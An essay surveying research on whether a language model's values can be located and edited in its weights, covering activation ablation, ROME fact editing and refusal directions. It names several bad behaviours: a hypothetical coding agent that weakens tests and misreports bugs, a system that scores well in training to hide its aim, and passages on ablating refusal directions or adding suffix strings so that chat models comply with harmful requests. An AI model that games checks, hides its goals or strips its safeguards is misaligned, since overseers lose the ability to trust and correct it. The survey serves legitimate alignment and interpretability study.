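# Whether a neural network's goals and values are localized enough to edit in its weights

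## The claim that a trained model's values can be edited

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers. Programmers write the short piece of code that does the arithmetic, but training sets the numbers, through small adjustments repeated until the network's outputs score well. The numbers are then stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can read and change any of them. A surgeon can't find the cruelty in a cruel adult and remove it. A developer who discovers a bad value in a trained AI model seems to be better placed, since the value must be somewhere in the numbers and the developer can change them. On this view, a bad value found after training need not be permanent.

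Whether a trained model's values can be edited depends on how the network represents them. If a value depends on a small part of the computation that researchers can find, a developer might remove the value without changing anything else. If it depends on computation throughout the network, access to every weight may help much less than it seems to.

### Optimists and sceptics about access

The best-known argument that access to a network's weights is grounds for optimism comes from the interpretability researcher Nora Belrose. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Belrose compares training a network with raising a child. Electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of the brain's 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, so parents rely on role models, rewards and punishments, and children sometimes do the opposite of what was intended. With full access to a brain, Belrose argues, one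 could calculate exactly which changes to the synapses would produce the desired behavior. Developers have that access to an artificial network and use it every time they train one. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the network's score on any criterion the developer picks. Gradient descent then changes all the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeats. Belrose considers this process almost impossible to trick, because a secret plan is itself part of the computation being adjusted, and a plan that does nothing for the score will tend to disappear. In a discussion of the white-box argument, Belrose added that running such an optimizer on a network costs essentially nothing. Later in 2023, Belrose and Quintin Pope made the case again in the essay *AI is easy to control*.

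In *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (2023), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, granted that having a network's weights is a reason for hope, but saw a "huge gap" between having them and understanding what goes on inside the network. He also argued that in coming to understand networks well enough to align them, people would probably first learn how to make them much more capable.

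Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, developed the point in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplements. One supplement, *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, contrasts modern networks with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained what each number in the program meant and predicted with some confidence what changing it would do. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that present AI is understood less than a thousandth as well, though they admit they did not calculate the figure.

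Their best example of progress is a successful intervention. In late 2024, many language models gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger. Researchers at Transluce looked at which internal numbers were most active when a small Llama model handled the question, and found that some of the strongest were associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but noted that the same fix would have been trivial in a five-line program. The intervention also changed only the model's internal activity during a run and left its weights as they were.

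In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a case closer to values, that of xAI's chatbot Grok. After its developers instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Elon Musk tried rewriting the instructions, complained that the problem was in the underlying model, and then proposed training new versions on cleaner data. The episode suggests that nobody at the company could fix the fault by editing the weights directly.

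Interpretability, the study of what networks learn and how they compute it, has grown a great deal since then. But in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an "interpretability gap" between what models do and what anyone knows about how they do it. They warn that the gap may widen as models grow.

Pope replied in a comment under Soares's post that Soares had misread the argument, which had almost nothing to do with interpretability. The claim was that optimizers with access to a system's internals control it better than optimizers without that access, even if the person running them has no idea how the system works.

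I think it is fair to Pope to take that reply at face value, but it has a price.

Gradient descent can act on a bad value only if that value affects the training score. Mikhail Samin argued in *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* (2023) that a capable system with almost any aim could score well in training if it understood that scoring well served the aim. Gradient descent would then improve the system's skill and leave its aim unchanged. If Samin is right, editing is attractive because it would change the value directly, however the system behaved in training. But editing requires knowledge of where the value is in the network, whereas Pope's optimizer can work without it. The claim that developers can remove values cleanly is therefore stronger than the one Belrose and Pope defend, and it needs a separate argument.

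### Weights, activations and directions

A neural network's weights are the numbers set by training. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion of them, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe their arrangement in *A Full Description of an LLM*. The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of 16,384 numbers for each token. A text of 1,000 tokens starts out as about 16.4 million numbers. These numbers are activations, which the network computes anew for each input while its weights stay the same.

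Llama is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It has 126 layers, and each layer does two things: an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step processes each token separately. Neither step replaces the token's list of numbers. Each adds its result to the list. This running list is the residual stream, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens to a shared memory that every layer can read from and write to. Leaving out some details, one can write

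$$r_{\ell+1} = r_\ell + w_\ell(r_\ell),$$

where $r_\ell$ is the stream as it reaches layer $\ell$ and $w_\ell(r_\ell)$ is whatever that layer adds.

A list of 16,384 numbers is also a point in a space of 16,384 dimensions. A direction in that space is a vector $v$ of length one, and its strength in an activation $r$ is the dot product $v \cdot r$. In a toy stream with three numbers, if $r = (2, 1, 2)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, the strength is $2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2$. Researchers steer a model by adding a positive multiple of $v$ to the activations while it runs, which raises the strength. They ablate the direction by reducing its strength to zero, which in this example means subtracting $2v$ from $r$ to get $(0.8, -0.6, 2)$.

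Researchers hope that some directions in a model's residual stream stand for something a person would recognize. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a linear feature as such a direction. To find one, researchers usually compare the model's activations on examples that show a property with its activations on examples that do not. Karayalçin (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, notes that these directions can guide changes to weights as well as steering.

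Developers have two ways to change a finished model's weights. Fine-tuning is more training, usually on a smaller set of chosen examples, and gradient descent determines which weights change. In a weight edit, the developer calculates a lasting change to chosen weights. In *Scalpel and Brush* (2026), an AI agent edited a small language model to bring its answers to mathematics problems closer to a reference notation, after instructing the model to use the notation had not worked. The edits changed between 0.0002 and 0.0084 percent of the weights. The example gives an idea of how small an edit can be, though notation is very different from cruelty.

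### Dispositions and goals

The word "value" covers two things that may be quite different inside a network. One is a disposition, a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across situations. For example, a model that praises every business plan a user shows it, good or bad, has a disposition to flatter.

A goal is an outcome that a system pursues by different means as circumstances change. Suppose a coding agent's goal is to get its changes approved. It writes sound code when the tests are strict, weakens the tests when it can alter them, and writes a persuasive summary that leaves out the bugs when a human reviewer decides. These behaviors look quite different, and the first is what the developer wants.

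The line between the two is not always sharp. A commenter on Samin's post gave some examples. A chess engine that searches ahead chooses its move by estimating how good each resulting position would be. Some cicadas emerge every 17 years, in numbers too large for predators to eat them all, but selection gave them this habit and no cicada is aiming at anything. The bacterium *E. coli* falls between these cases. It swims straight while nutrients are increasing and tumbles at random when they fall, so it ends up where the food is without representing the food's location. An edit to the chess engine's goal has an obvious target, the part that scores positions, whereas the bacterium has only its rule for tumbling to edit.

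### Four tests for a surgical edit

*From Latents to Wires* (2026) treats an open model as an "editable program" for whoever holds its weights, and defines an edit as removing a named target while preserving other capabilities. This definition is a little too weak for values, because a bad value could disappear in testing and return in deployment. For this argument, a surgical edit has to pass four tests.

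Effect means that the behavior changes. After an edit against flattery, for example, the model tells a user that a bad business plan is bad. Specificity means that little else changes. The model can still do algebra, comfort someone who is grieving, and agree with a user who is right.

Coverage means that the change holds across contexts, languages and roles. The flattery should be gone in French as well as English, and when the model plays a teacher or works through a long task on its own. Even an edit to a single fact can lack coverage. Stanford HAI's *How do we fix and update large language models* gives the example of teaching a model that Rishi Sunak is prime minister of the United Kingdom, as he then was. Adjusting billions of weights for one fact would be excessive, but if the adjustment is too small, the model might give the new name only when the question is worded in one particular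 way.

Durability means that the change survives further training. Companies routinely fine-tune models for new products, and people who download open models fine-tune them for their own purposes. If fine-tuning on a few hundred customer-service transcripts brings the flattery back, the edit suppressed it without removing it.

An edit can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, setting every weight to zero would stop the flattery in all languages, but it would also remove all of the model's abilities.

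### The argument in four premises

With these terms in hand, the case for clean editing runs as follows.

Premise 1: Dispositions correspond to low-dimensional structure in the network, meaning one direction or a few, out of the thousands of dimensions available.

Premise 2: A weight edit can change that structure and leave the rest of the network intact.

Premise 3: The change holds in new situations and under further training.

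Premise 4: What holds for the traits that researchers have tested holds for goals.

Conclusion: A developer who finds a bad goal in a trained model can remove it cleanly.

The first premise is empirical, and the best-known candidates for evidence are a direction that controls whether chat models refuse harmful requests and a feature linked to a misaligned persona. Correlation is not enough to establish the premise, because a direction might track flattery very accurately and still play no part in producing it. Changing that direction would then have no effect on how much the model flatters.

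The second premise covers the tests of effect and specificity. The edit itself is simple. Each layer writes to the residual stream through weight matrices, and a developer can replace such a matrix $W$ with $W - vv^{\top}W$, which cannot write anything along $v$. Doing this for every matrix that writes to the stream makes the ablation permanent. It is doubtful that the edit would "leave the rest intact". As Karayalçin points out, a large model can learn more feature directions than its stream has dimensions, so they cannot all be at right angles, and removing one may remove part of others.

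The third premise is that an edit works across situations and lasts. This does not follow from the second premise, because a developer can only check the edit in situations someone thought to try, and later training may restore what the edit removed.

The fourth premise extends the argument from flattery and refusal to the kind of value that worries people most. Someone who accepted only the first three would have a good method for correcting a model's manners and habits, but would have settled nothing about its goals.

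### The rival picture

On the rival view, a disposition is produced jointly by many parts of the model rather than contained in any one of them. A model might flatter because it tends to accept whatever a user presupposes, has learned that encouragement usually follows a description of someone's plans, and guesses from the user's tone what answer would please. Weakening one of these tendencies would reduce the flattery somewhat. But each has other uses, so removing them all would damage a good deal of behavior that the developer wants to keep.

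Barez and colleagues trace the idea that networks spread concepts across many units to 1986 work by Geoffrey Hinton and others. This spreading does not by itself count against the first premise. The toy direction $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ already involves two numbers, and a direction in Llama's stream can involve all 16,384 and still be a single direction that one calculation removes. The rival picture also requires many separate contributions, at different layers and in different directions, that no small set of directions captures.

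If a disposition is low-dimensional, removing the right direction should eliminate it nearly everywhere, with little damage to other abilities. If many parts of the network produce it jointly, edits should weaken it gradually, other parts should sometimes compensate, and more thorough edits should do more damage to other abilities. Mixed cases are also possible. Many parts may contribute to a disposition but pass their results through one narrow point, and an edit there could change the behavior while leaving those parts intact.

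## Controlling a behavior at one point and storing it in one place

If an edit at one point changes a behavior, calling that behavior localized could mean three things. Localized control means that changing one direction in the activations changes the behavior. Localized computation means that one part of the network, perhaps a single layer or a few attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention step), produces the behavior. Localized storage means that a few weights hold what the network learned, so resetting them would remove the behavior.

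If there is a bottleneck, the claim about control can be true while the other two are false. For example, if twenty springs feed a village through one pipe, a valve on that pipe controls all of the village's water, even though the water comes from the springs.

When a user describes a plan, forty components in different layers might each add 0.1 to the residual stream along some direction, each in response to something different. The total is 4, and later layers produce praise whenever it exceeds 3, so the model flatters the user. Removing the direction takes the total to zero and stops the flattery, but removing any five components only lowers it to 3.5, and the flattery continues. One direction therefore controls the behavior, even though the weights of all forty components store it. Editing that direction also leaves intact most of the computation that determined when to flatter.

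A transformer's design guarantees a bottleneck of sorts. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) points out that everything earlier layers contribute at the last token of a text has to enter the residual stream there. But that stream has thousands of dimensions, and later attention steps can also bring in information from other tokens, so only experiments can show whether a behavior passes through a single direction.

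### The algebra of removing a direction

Write $x$ for an activation in the residual stream and $r$ for a direction. Researchers usually find $r$ by subtracting the mean activation on texts without the behavior from the mean on texts that show it:

$$d = \mu_{\text{with}} - \mu_{\text{without}}, \qquad r = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}.$$

Suppose a toy stream has two numbers, and the mean activation is $(4, 5)$ for flattering answers and $(1, 1)$ for candid ones. The difference is $(3, 4)$, and dividing it by its length, 5, gives $r = (0.6, 0.8)$. In a real model, each layer and token position gives a different vector. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested every candidate vector on held-out prompts and kept the most effective.

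In this notation, steering and ablation look like this:

$$\text{steering: } x \to x + \alpha r \qquad\qquad \text{ablation: } x \to x - r(r \cdot x).$$

With $\alpha = 5$, steering moves the average candid activation from $(1, 1)$ to $(4, 5)$, the average flattering activation. Ablation moves both averages to $(0.16, -0.12)$, which removes the difference in means that later layers could use to distinguish the two groups. Arditi and colleagues steer at a single layer but ablate at every layer and every token, because otherwise a later layer could write the direction back.

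The permanent version of the ablation replaces each matrix $W$ that writes to the stream with

$$W' = W - r(r^{\top}W).$$

For any input $z$, the new matrix produces $W'z = Wz - r(r \cdot Wz)$, which is the old output with its component along $r$ ablated. The stream is a sum of such outputs, so it has no component along $r$, provided the developer also removes $r$ from any constant terms the layers add. Arditi and colleagues show that the edited model behaves exactly like the original model under ablation.

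Take a matrix whose first column is $(2, 1)$. That column's strength along $r$ is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$, so the edit subtracts $2r = (1.2, 1.6)$ and leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$. The new column has no component along $r$, because $0.6 \times 0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0$. With a second column of $(-1, 2)$, the whole edit is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 0.6 \\ 1.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -1.6 \\ -0.6 & 1.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

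Both columns of the subtracted matrix are multiples of $r$, so it has rank one, the lowest rank possible for a matrix that isn't all zeros.

The edit is therefore small in that the 16,384 numbers in $r$ determine all of it, but it usually changes nearly every entry in 253 matrices. Each of Llama 3.1 405B's 126 layers has one matrix that writes the result of its attention step and one that writes the result of its feed-forward step, and the table that turns tokens into their first activations brings the total to 253. The notation edits in *Scalpel and Brush* were small in a different way, because they changed very few weights. The low rank of an ablation also doesn't show where the model stored the behavior. The developer doesn't need to know this to make the edit, because it covers every place that could have written the direction.

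How much a removal costs an overlapping direction depends on the angle between them. Let $s$ be a second direction of length one, with cosine 0.5 to $r$. It splits into a part along $r$ and a part $u$ at right angles to it:

$$s = 0.5\,r + u, \qquad \lVert u \rVert^2 = 1 - 0.5^2 = 0.75.$$

Ablating $r$ leaves only $u$, so $s$ loses a quarter of its squared length. In general, the fraction lost is the square of the cosine between the two directions. Random directions in a stream of 16,384 numbers typically have a cosine of about 0.008, so the loss between unrelated directions is less than a hundredth of a percent. Ablation therefore mainly damages whatever the network represents along similar directions. If the direction for warmth toward an anxious user had a cosine of 0.5 with the direction for flattery, ablating flattery would weaken the warmth too. Overlap is only one source of side effects,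 and a small loss along an important direction could matter more than a large loss along an unimportant one.

### Why a successful edit is weak evidence of location

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether making a model more truthful by editing a few components shows that truthfulness was in those components. They used Alpaca-7B, a small chat model with 1,024 attention heads. Following an earlier method, they trained a simple classifier on each head's activations to tell true answers from false ones, and selected the 16 heads where it did best. At those heads, they added the difference between the mean activations for true and false answers, which made the model's answers more truthful. The same procedure at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. Taken alone, these results look like good evidence that the selected heads are special.

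Wang and Veitch then looked for the best possible edit at each set of heads by training the added vectors on pairs of true and false answers. At the selected heads, the trained edit worked about as well as fine-tuning without any restriction to particular heads, but it often worked just as well at the random ones. Of 24 heads drawn at random, five matched the unrestricted fine-tuning when edited alone, and the classifier had not done well on any of the five. The earlier contrast probably arose because the same activation statistics had determined both the choice of heads and the edit.

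This result covers one behavior in one small model, and a trained edit has more freedom than a difference of means. But one counterexample is enough to show that an edit can control truthfulness from a place that has no special role in producing it.

An edit can even work through a direction that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues describe how this happens when researchers copy an activation's strength along one direction from one prompt to another. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and later layers use only the second. A prompt about the Eiffel Tower gives $(2, 0)$ and a prompt about the Colosseum gives $(0, 0)$. Copying the whole activation from the first prompt to the second changes only the first number, so the answer stays the same. Copying only its strength along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ turns $(0, 0)$ into $(1, 1)$. The second number,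 which was 0 for both prompts, is now 1, so the answer may change through a pathway that was dormant.

Makelov and colleagues found directions like this inside the feed-forward steps of real models. Swapping the activation along one direction changed which city a model gave as a landmark's location, while swapping the step's entire internal activation did almost nothing. At a given token, information from earlier components must pass through the residual stream. They therefore consider it less prone to the illusion, which is some reassurance for researchers who look for traits there.

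### Where facts are stored and where edits work

The best evidence on storage comes from factual knowledge, because it is much easier to check whether a model has learned that the Space Needle is in Seattle than whether it has a value such as kindness. The work that popularized the subject began with *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022). They applied a method called causal tracing to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. They ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then ran it again with random noise added to the name so that it usually failed to give the right answer. They then repeated the noisy run while restoring one activation at a time from the clean run. An activation that restores the right answer must carry information about the fact.

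Across 1,000 facts, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward steps accounted for much more of the effect at that token than attention did. Meng and colleagues hypothesized that feed-forward steps in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes its name.

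To test this they built an editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second matrix of a feed-forward step as a memory that takes in a key and returns a value. The key $k_*$ is the average activation that goes into the matrix at the end of the subject's name. Gradient descent finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer. ROME then changes the matrix to

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*},$$

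where $C$ summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text, so that the edit disturbs other memories as little as possible. Substituting $k_*$ gives $\hat W k_* = v_*$, as intended. Like the removal of a direction, this change has rank one, but it affects one matrix in one layer. It also depends on the input: a key unlike $k_*$ mostly gets its old value back, whereas ablating a direction affects every output that contains it. On a standard test, ROME produced the new answer 99.8 percent of the time.

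Tracing had pointed to the middle layers and editing there worked, so the two results seemed to confirm each other. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they agreed for individual facts, using 652 that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, could complete correctly. For each fact, the researchers measured how much of the lost probability came back when tracing restored a given layer, and how well ROME could write in a false answer at that layer. If facts are best edited where they are stored, the two measurements should rise together.

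Tracing results did not predict where editing would succeed. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation between the two was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent. These figures probably exaggerate slightly how much more the layer matters than the tracing results, because ROME scored above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. Still, the high scores show that ROME could overwrite facts at layers where tracing showed little sign of them.

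Tracing is also a poor guide to erasing a true fact, which would be closer to cutting out a value than inserting a false fact is. Hase and colleagues tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and two other kinds of edit, with four editing methods. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 percent of the variation in how well the edits worked. It helped most on an artificial task they had designed to resemble tracing, and even there a developer would have done better to ignore the tracing results and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

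They explained that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Because the stream accumulates information, an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. They also concluded that tracing and editing answer different questions. Neither method measures storage directly. Tracing shows where information passes during a computation, and a successful edit shows where an intervention can control the answer.

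Makelov and colleagues later offered a mechanism, showing that a ROME edit in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL is nearly the same as removing a direction from the activations inside the feed-forward step. The removal had almost no effect without a component of that direction that does not itself affect later layers. ROME can thus activate a dormant pathway in a layer that plays no part in recalling the fact. This doesn't matter if the goal is only to change the model's answer, but it means that a successful edit does not show where the fact was stored.

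Newer work mostly supports Hase and colleagues. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites a follow-up that reached the same conclusion with more models, and uses gradients instead of tracing to choose where to edit. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) found that tracing can point to different layers for the same fact, depending on the wording of the prompt. The Eiffel Tower's location traced to layer 16, 12 or 20. General rules may not have a single location either. In *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), formulas and verbal descriptions of rules traced to layers 2 to 4 of GPT-J, and particular instances traced to layers 13 to 15.

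The mismatch doesn't appear in every model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, tracing results and editing success had a rank correlation of 0.98 across layers. The correlation was only 0.33 in Dream, because editing also worked beyond the layers that tracing had picked out.

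### Fact editing in 2025 and 2026

ROME and the study by Hase and colleagues are now dated, and both used models far smaller than today's. Later methods reported nearly perfect scores but did much worse on harder tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six methods to correct a Llama 2 chat model's wrong answers. The edits succeeded 38.5 percent of the time on average, against about 96 percent in earlier reports. Earlier tests had hidden many errors by feeding the model the correct words of the answer as it generated each one and cutting off its output at the right length.

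An edited model can also give the new answer when it shouldn't. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited a model to change an actress's native language from French to English. When asked to complete a sentence about what her native language "is not", the model still tended to answer English. On one common set of facts, nine editing methods made a Llama 3 model give the edited answer to 96 to 98 percent of ordinary prompts and 67 to 77 percent of negated ones. On another set, the model gave the edited answer to only 4 to 8 percent of negated prompts, so the failure is less uniform than the paper's title suggests.

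ROME's algebra explains the failure. The key comes from the end of the subject's name, which a left-to-right model processes before it reaches "is" or "is not". The edit therefore adds the same vector to the residual stream in both cases, and whether the model's output differs between them depends on how later layers handle that vector.

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) also found that most methods that change weights collapse as edits accumulate, and that the model's mathematical reasoning often collapses too. Looking up the new fact in a store of text worked better than any of these methods. The most resilient of them was AlphaEdit, which restricts each change so that it preserves a sample of existing knowledge. A Llama 3.1 model edited with AlphaEdit gave the new fact about 69 percent of the time, but answered only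 about 9 percent of questions that required reasoning from it. Ren and colleagues hypothesize that the collapse arises from directions in which activations normally vary very little, so that even a small edit is a relatively large disturbance. They caution against rejecting weight edits altogether.

Part of the collapse seems to have a simpler cause, which is that the edits were made one after another. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with calculating all the edits together. AlphaEdit and an older method failed after about 2,000 edits made one at a time, whereas edits calculated together still worked at 10,000. Their new update rule handles edits as they arrive but, apart from rounding errors, reaches the same weights as the joint calculation. This helps anyone with thousands of facts to update, but a developer who wants to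 remove one bad value has more reason to worry about edits that change an answer without changing what follows from it.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested for this by implanting 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model that had absorbed this would use the higher temperature when writing code for a smart oven, and allow for it when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. AlphaEdit often changed one consequence of a fact and left the others alone. Fine-tuning on tens of thousands of invented documents that took the false fact for granted did much better, and the model usually kept the new belief when another model argued against it. Fine-tuning was less reliable for claims that contradict basic science. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems,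 but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text. Still, fine-tuning produced the more thorough change without any attempt to locate the fact, which fits Pope's argument that an optimizer can control a network without anyone understanding it.

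## Refusal: one direction or several

Most chat models refuse when a user asks for a blackmail letter. Developers train them to do this and have little reason to remove the behavior, but researchers have studied the internal structure of refusal more closely than that of any other disposition. That makes it the best test of the premise that dispositions correspond to one direction or a few.

### The single-direction result

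Arditi and colleagues published the result that later studies build on or dispute. In each of 13 open chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights, they computed the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions, then tried removing and adding that direction. The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions before the removal and mostly complied afterwards. In Llama 3 8B, the share of answers containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 95 percent to 1 percent.

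Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". It also declined to list some present continuous verbs, which it called illegal and unethical.

The edit probably works through a pathway that the model normally uses, though an edit doesn't have to. In the smallest model, Arditi and colleagues studied a nonsense string that stops refusals when it follows a harmful request. The string lowered the activation along the refusal direction almost to the level of harmless requests, while random text of the same length left it high. The activation along this direction therefore rises and falls with refusal even when nobody intervenes on it. The eight attention heads that contribute most to the direction lie in four different layers, so the computation behind refusal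 is more spread out than the direction that controls it.

### How the edit does on the four tests

The edit worked well in some models and poorly in others. Arditi and colleagues gave the edited models 159 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. The edited Qwen 7B complied with 79 percent of them. Llama 2 7B complied with 80 percent when it had no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation), but with only 23 percent when it had its default one. The 70-billion-weight version complied with 63 percent without the system prompt and 4 percent with it.

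Llama 2's default prompt tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, but this instruction alone doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the same prompt made little difference to the edited Qwen models. Arditi and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 responds more strongly to system prompts in general. Whatever the reason, an edit that mostly fails when the developer's usual instructions are present is limited in the conditions it covers as well as in the size of its effect.

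Specificity was better. On tests of general knowledge, science questions, common sense and arithmetic, the edited models scored less than one point lower on average. The main exceptions were Qwen 7B, which lost 6.3 points on school mathematics problems, and Yi 34B, which had smaller losses. Scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, fell in all 13 models, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. When asked why the government lies about the truth that UFOs are alien ships, the original Llama 3 8B disputed the premise, while the edited model called it "the eternal question" and suggested that governments might want to prevent a panic. Refusing a request and rejecting a false premise may rely partly on the same mechanism inside the model, or the edit may have removed more than refusal.

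A single refusal direction may also not cover every language. Earlier work had found roughly parallel refusal directions in every language it examined. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found this only for Belarusian. Adding or removing the English direction also had the strongest effect in Belarusian. The Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one, with a cosine of about −0.01, at the layer where the researchers had extracted the English direction. Bashkir had a refusal signal, but it peaked five to ten layers later.

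Arditi and colleagues report no test of whether the edit lasts, so ordinary further training might bring refusal back. They call their work an "existence proof" of such a direction. It is good evidence that one direction can control a disposition in many models, but the edit is not precise enough to be called surgical.

### Cones of refusal directions

Finding one direction that works does not rule out others. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions with gradient descent instead of taking a difference of means. They trained each direction so that adding it would cause refusal, while removing it would stop refusal and leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. Across seven models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion weights, removing these directions lowered TruthfulQA scores about 40 percent less than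 removing the difference of means, though no model matched its original score. Gemma 2 9B, for example, scored 61.1 before any edit, 52.8 after removing the difference of means and 56.7 after removing the trained direction. Some of the damage in the earlier study therefore probably came from an imprecise estimate of the direction.

They then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. The regions were cones. Given vectors $b_1, \dots, b_n$ of length one, all at right angles to each other, the cone they generate is

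$$\left\{\, \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \,\right\},$$

leaving out the zero vector. In two dimensions, with $b_1 = (1, 0)$ and $b_2 = (0, 1)$, this is the upper right quarter of the plane. It contains $(0.6, 0.8)$ but not $(0.6, -0.8)$. A three-dimensional cone has the shape of the corner of a room.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, and checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it at random. In cones with more dimensions, more of the sampled directions worked poorly. This decline began at fewer dimensions in small models than in large ones, perhaps because a larger residual stream has room for more distinct directions.

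A five-dimensional cone does not mean that an edit must remove five directions to stop refusal. Each direction in the cone is supposed to be enough by itself. To see how this is possible, suppose that a harmful request produces the activation $(2, 2)$, a harmless one produces $(0, 0)$, and the model refuses whenever the two numbers add up to more than 3. Removing $(1, 0)$ leaves $(0, 2)$, so the total falls to 2 and the refusal stops. Removing any direction $(c, s)$ of length one leaves a total of

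$$2 - 4cs,$$

which is at most 2 if neither $c$ nor $s$ is negative. Every direction in the quarter-plane therefore stops the refusal. Removing $(0.6, -0.8)$, which is outside the cone, leaves a total of 3.92, and the model still refuses.

But the toy model's decision depends only on the sum of the two numbers, which is proportional to the strength along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. So a cone of working directions can exist even if there is only one mechanism. Showing that there are several mechanisms requires showing that the directions act independently.

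Two perpendicular directions $r$ and $v$ can still affect each other. Removing $v$ from an activation leaves its strength along $r$ unchanged at that point in the network, but a later layer may write along $r$ only when the activation is strong enough along $v$. Removing $v$ early then prevents that layer from writing along $r$. Wollschläger and colleagues saw effects of this kind in Gemma 2 2B, where removing either of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers.

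They therefore proposed a stricter standard. Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. Even under this constraint they found several refusal directions, although each additional one suppressed refusal less well. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together suppressed refusal more, and removing four or more worked better than removing the difference-of-means direction.

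This is good evidence that more than one mechanism contributes to refusal. The main reason for caution is that training can find directions that control a behavior even though the model doesn't normally use them for it, as Wang and Veitch showed for truthfulness. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this by searching for text that would weaken one of the independent directions when added to a harmful request. The text they found overcame refusal 36 percent of the time, about as often as removing the direction did. Input text can therefore weaken the direction, but this does not prove that everyday refusals depend on it.

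### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models refuse for many reasons besides danger. They decline to say what they had for breakfast, to describe an image they can't see, or to answer a question that lacks a crucial detail. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. The refusals included those of hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, incomplete requests, and harmless requests that only look dangerous.

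In Gemma, the directions for different kinds of refusal typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, and a few pairs were nearly orthogonal. Sampling noise does not explain these differences, because two estimates of the direction for the same kind of refusal, made from separate sets of only 32 refused and 32 answered requests, usually had a cosine similarity above 0.95. Safety and policy refusals clustered together, separately from refusals related to missing information or the model's limitations.

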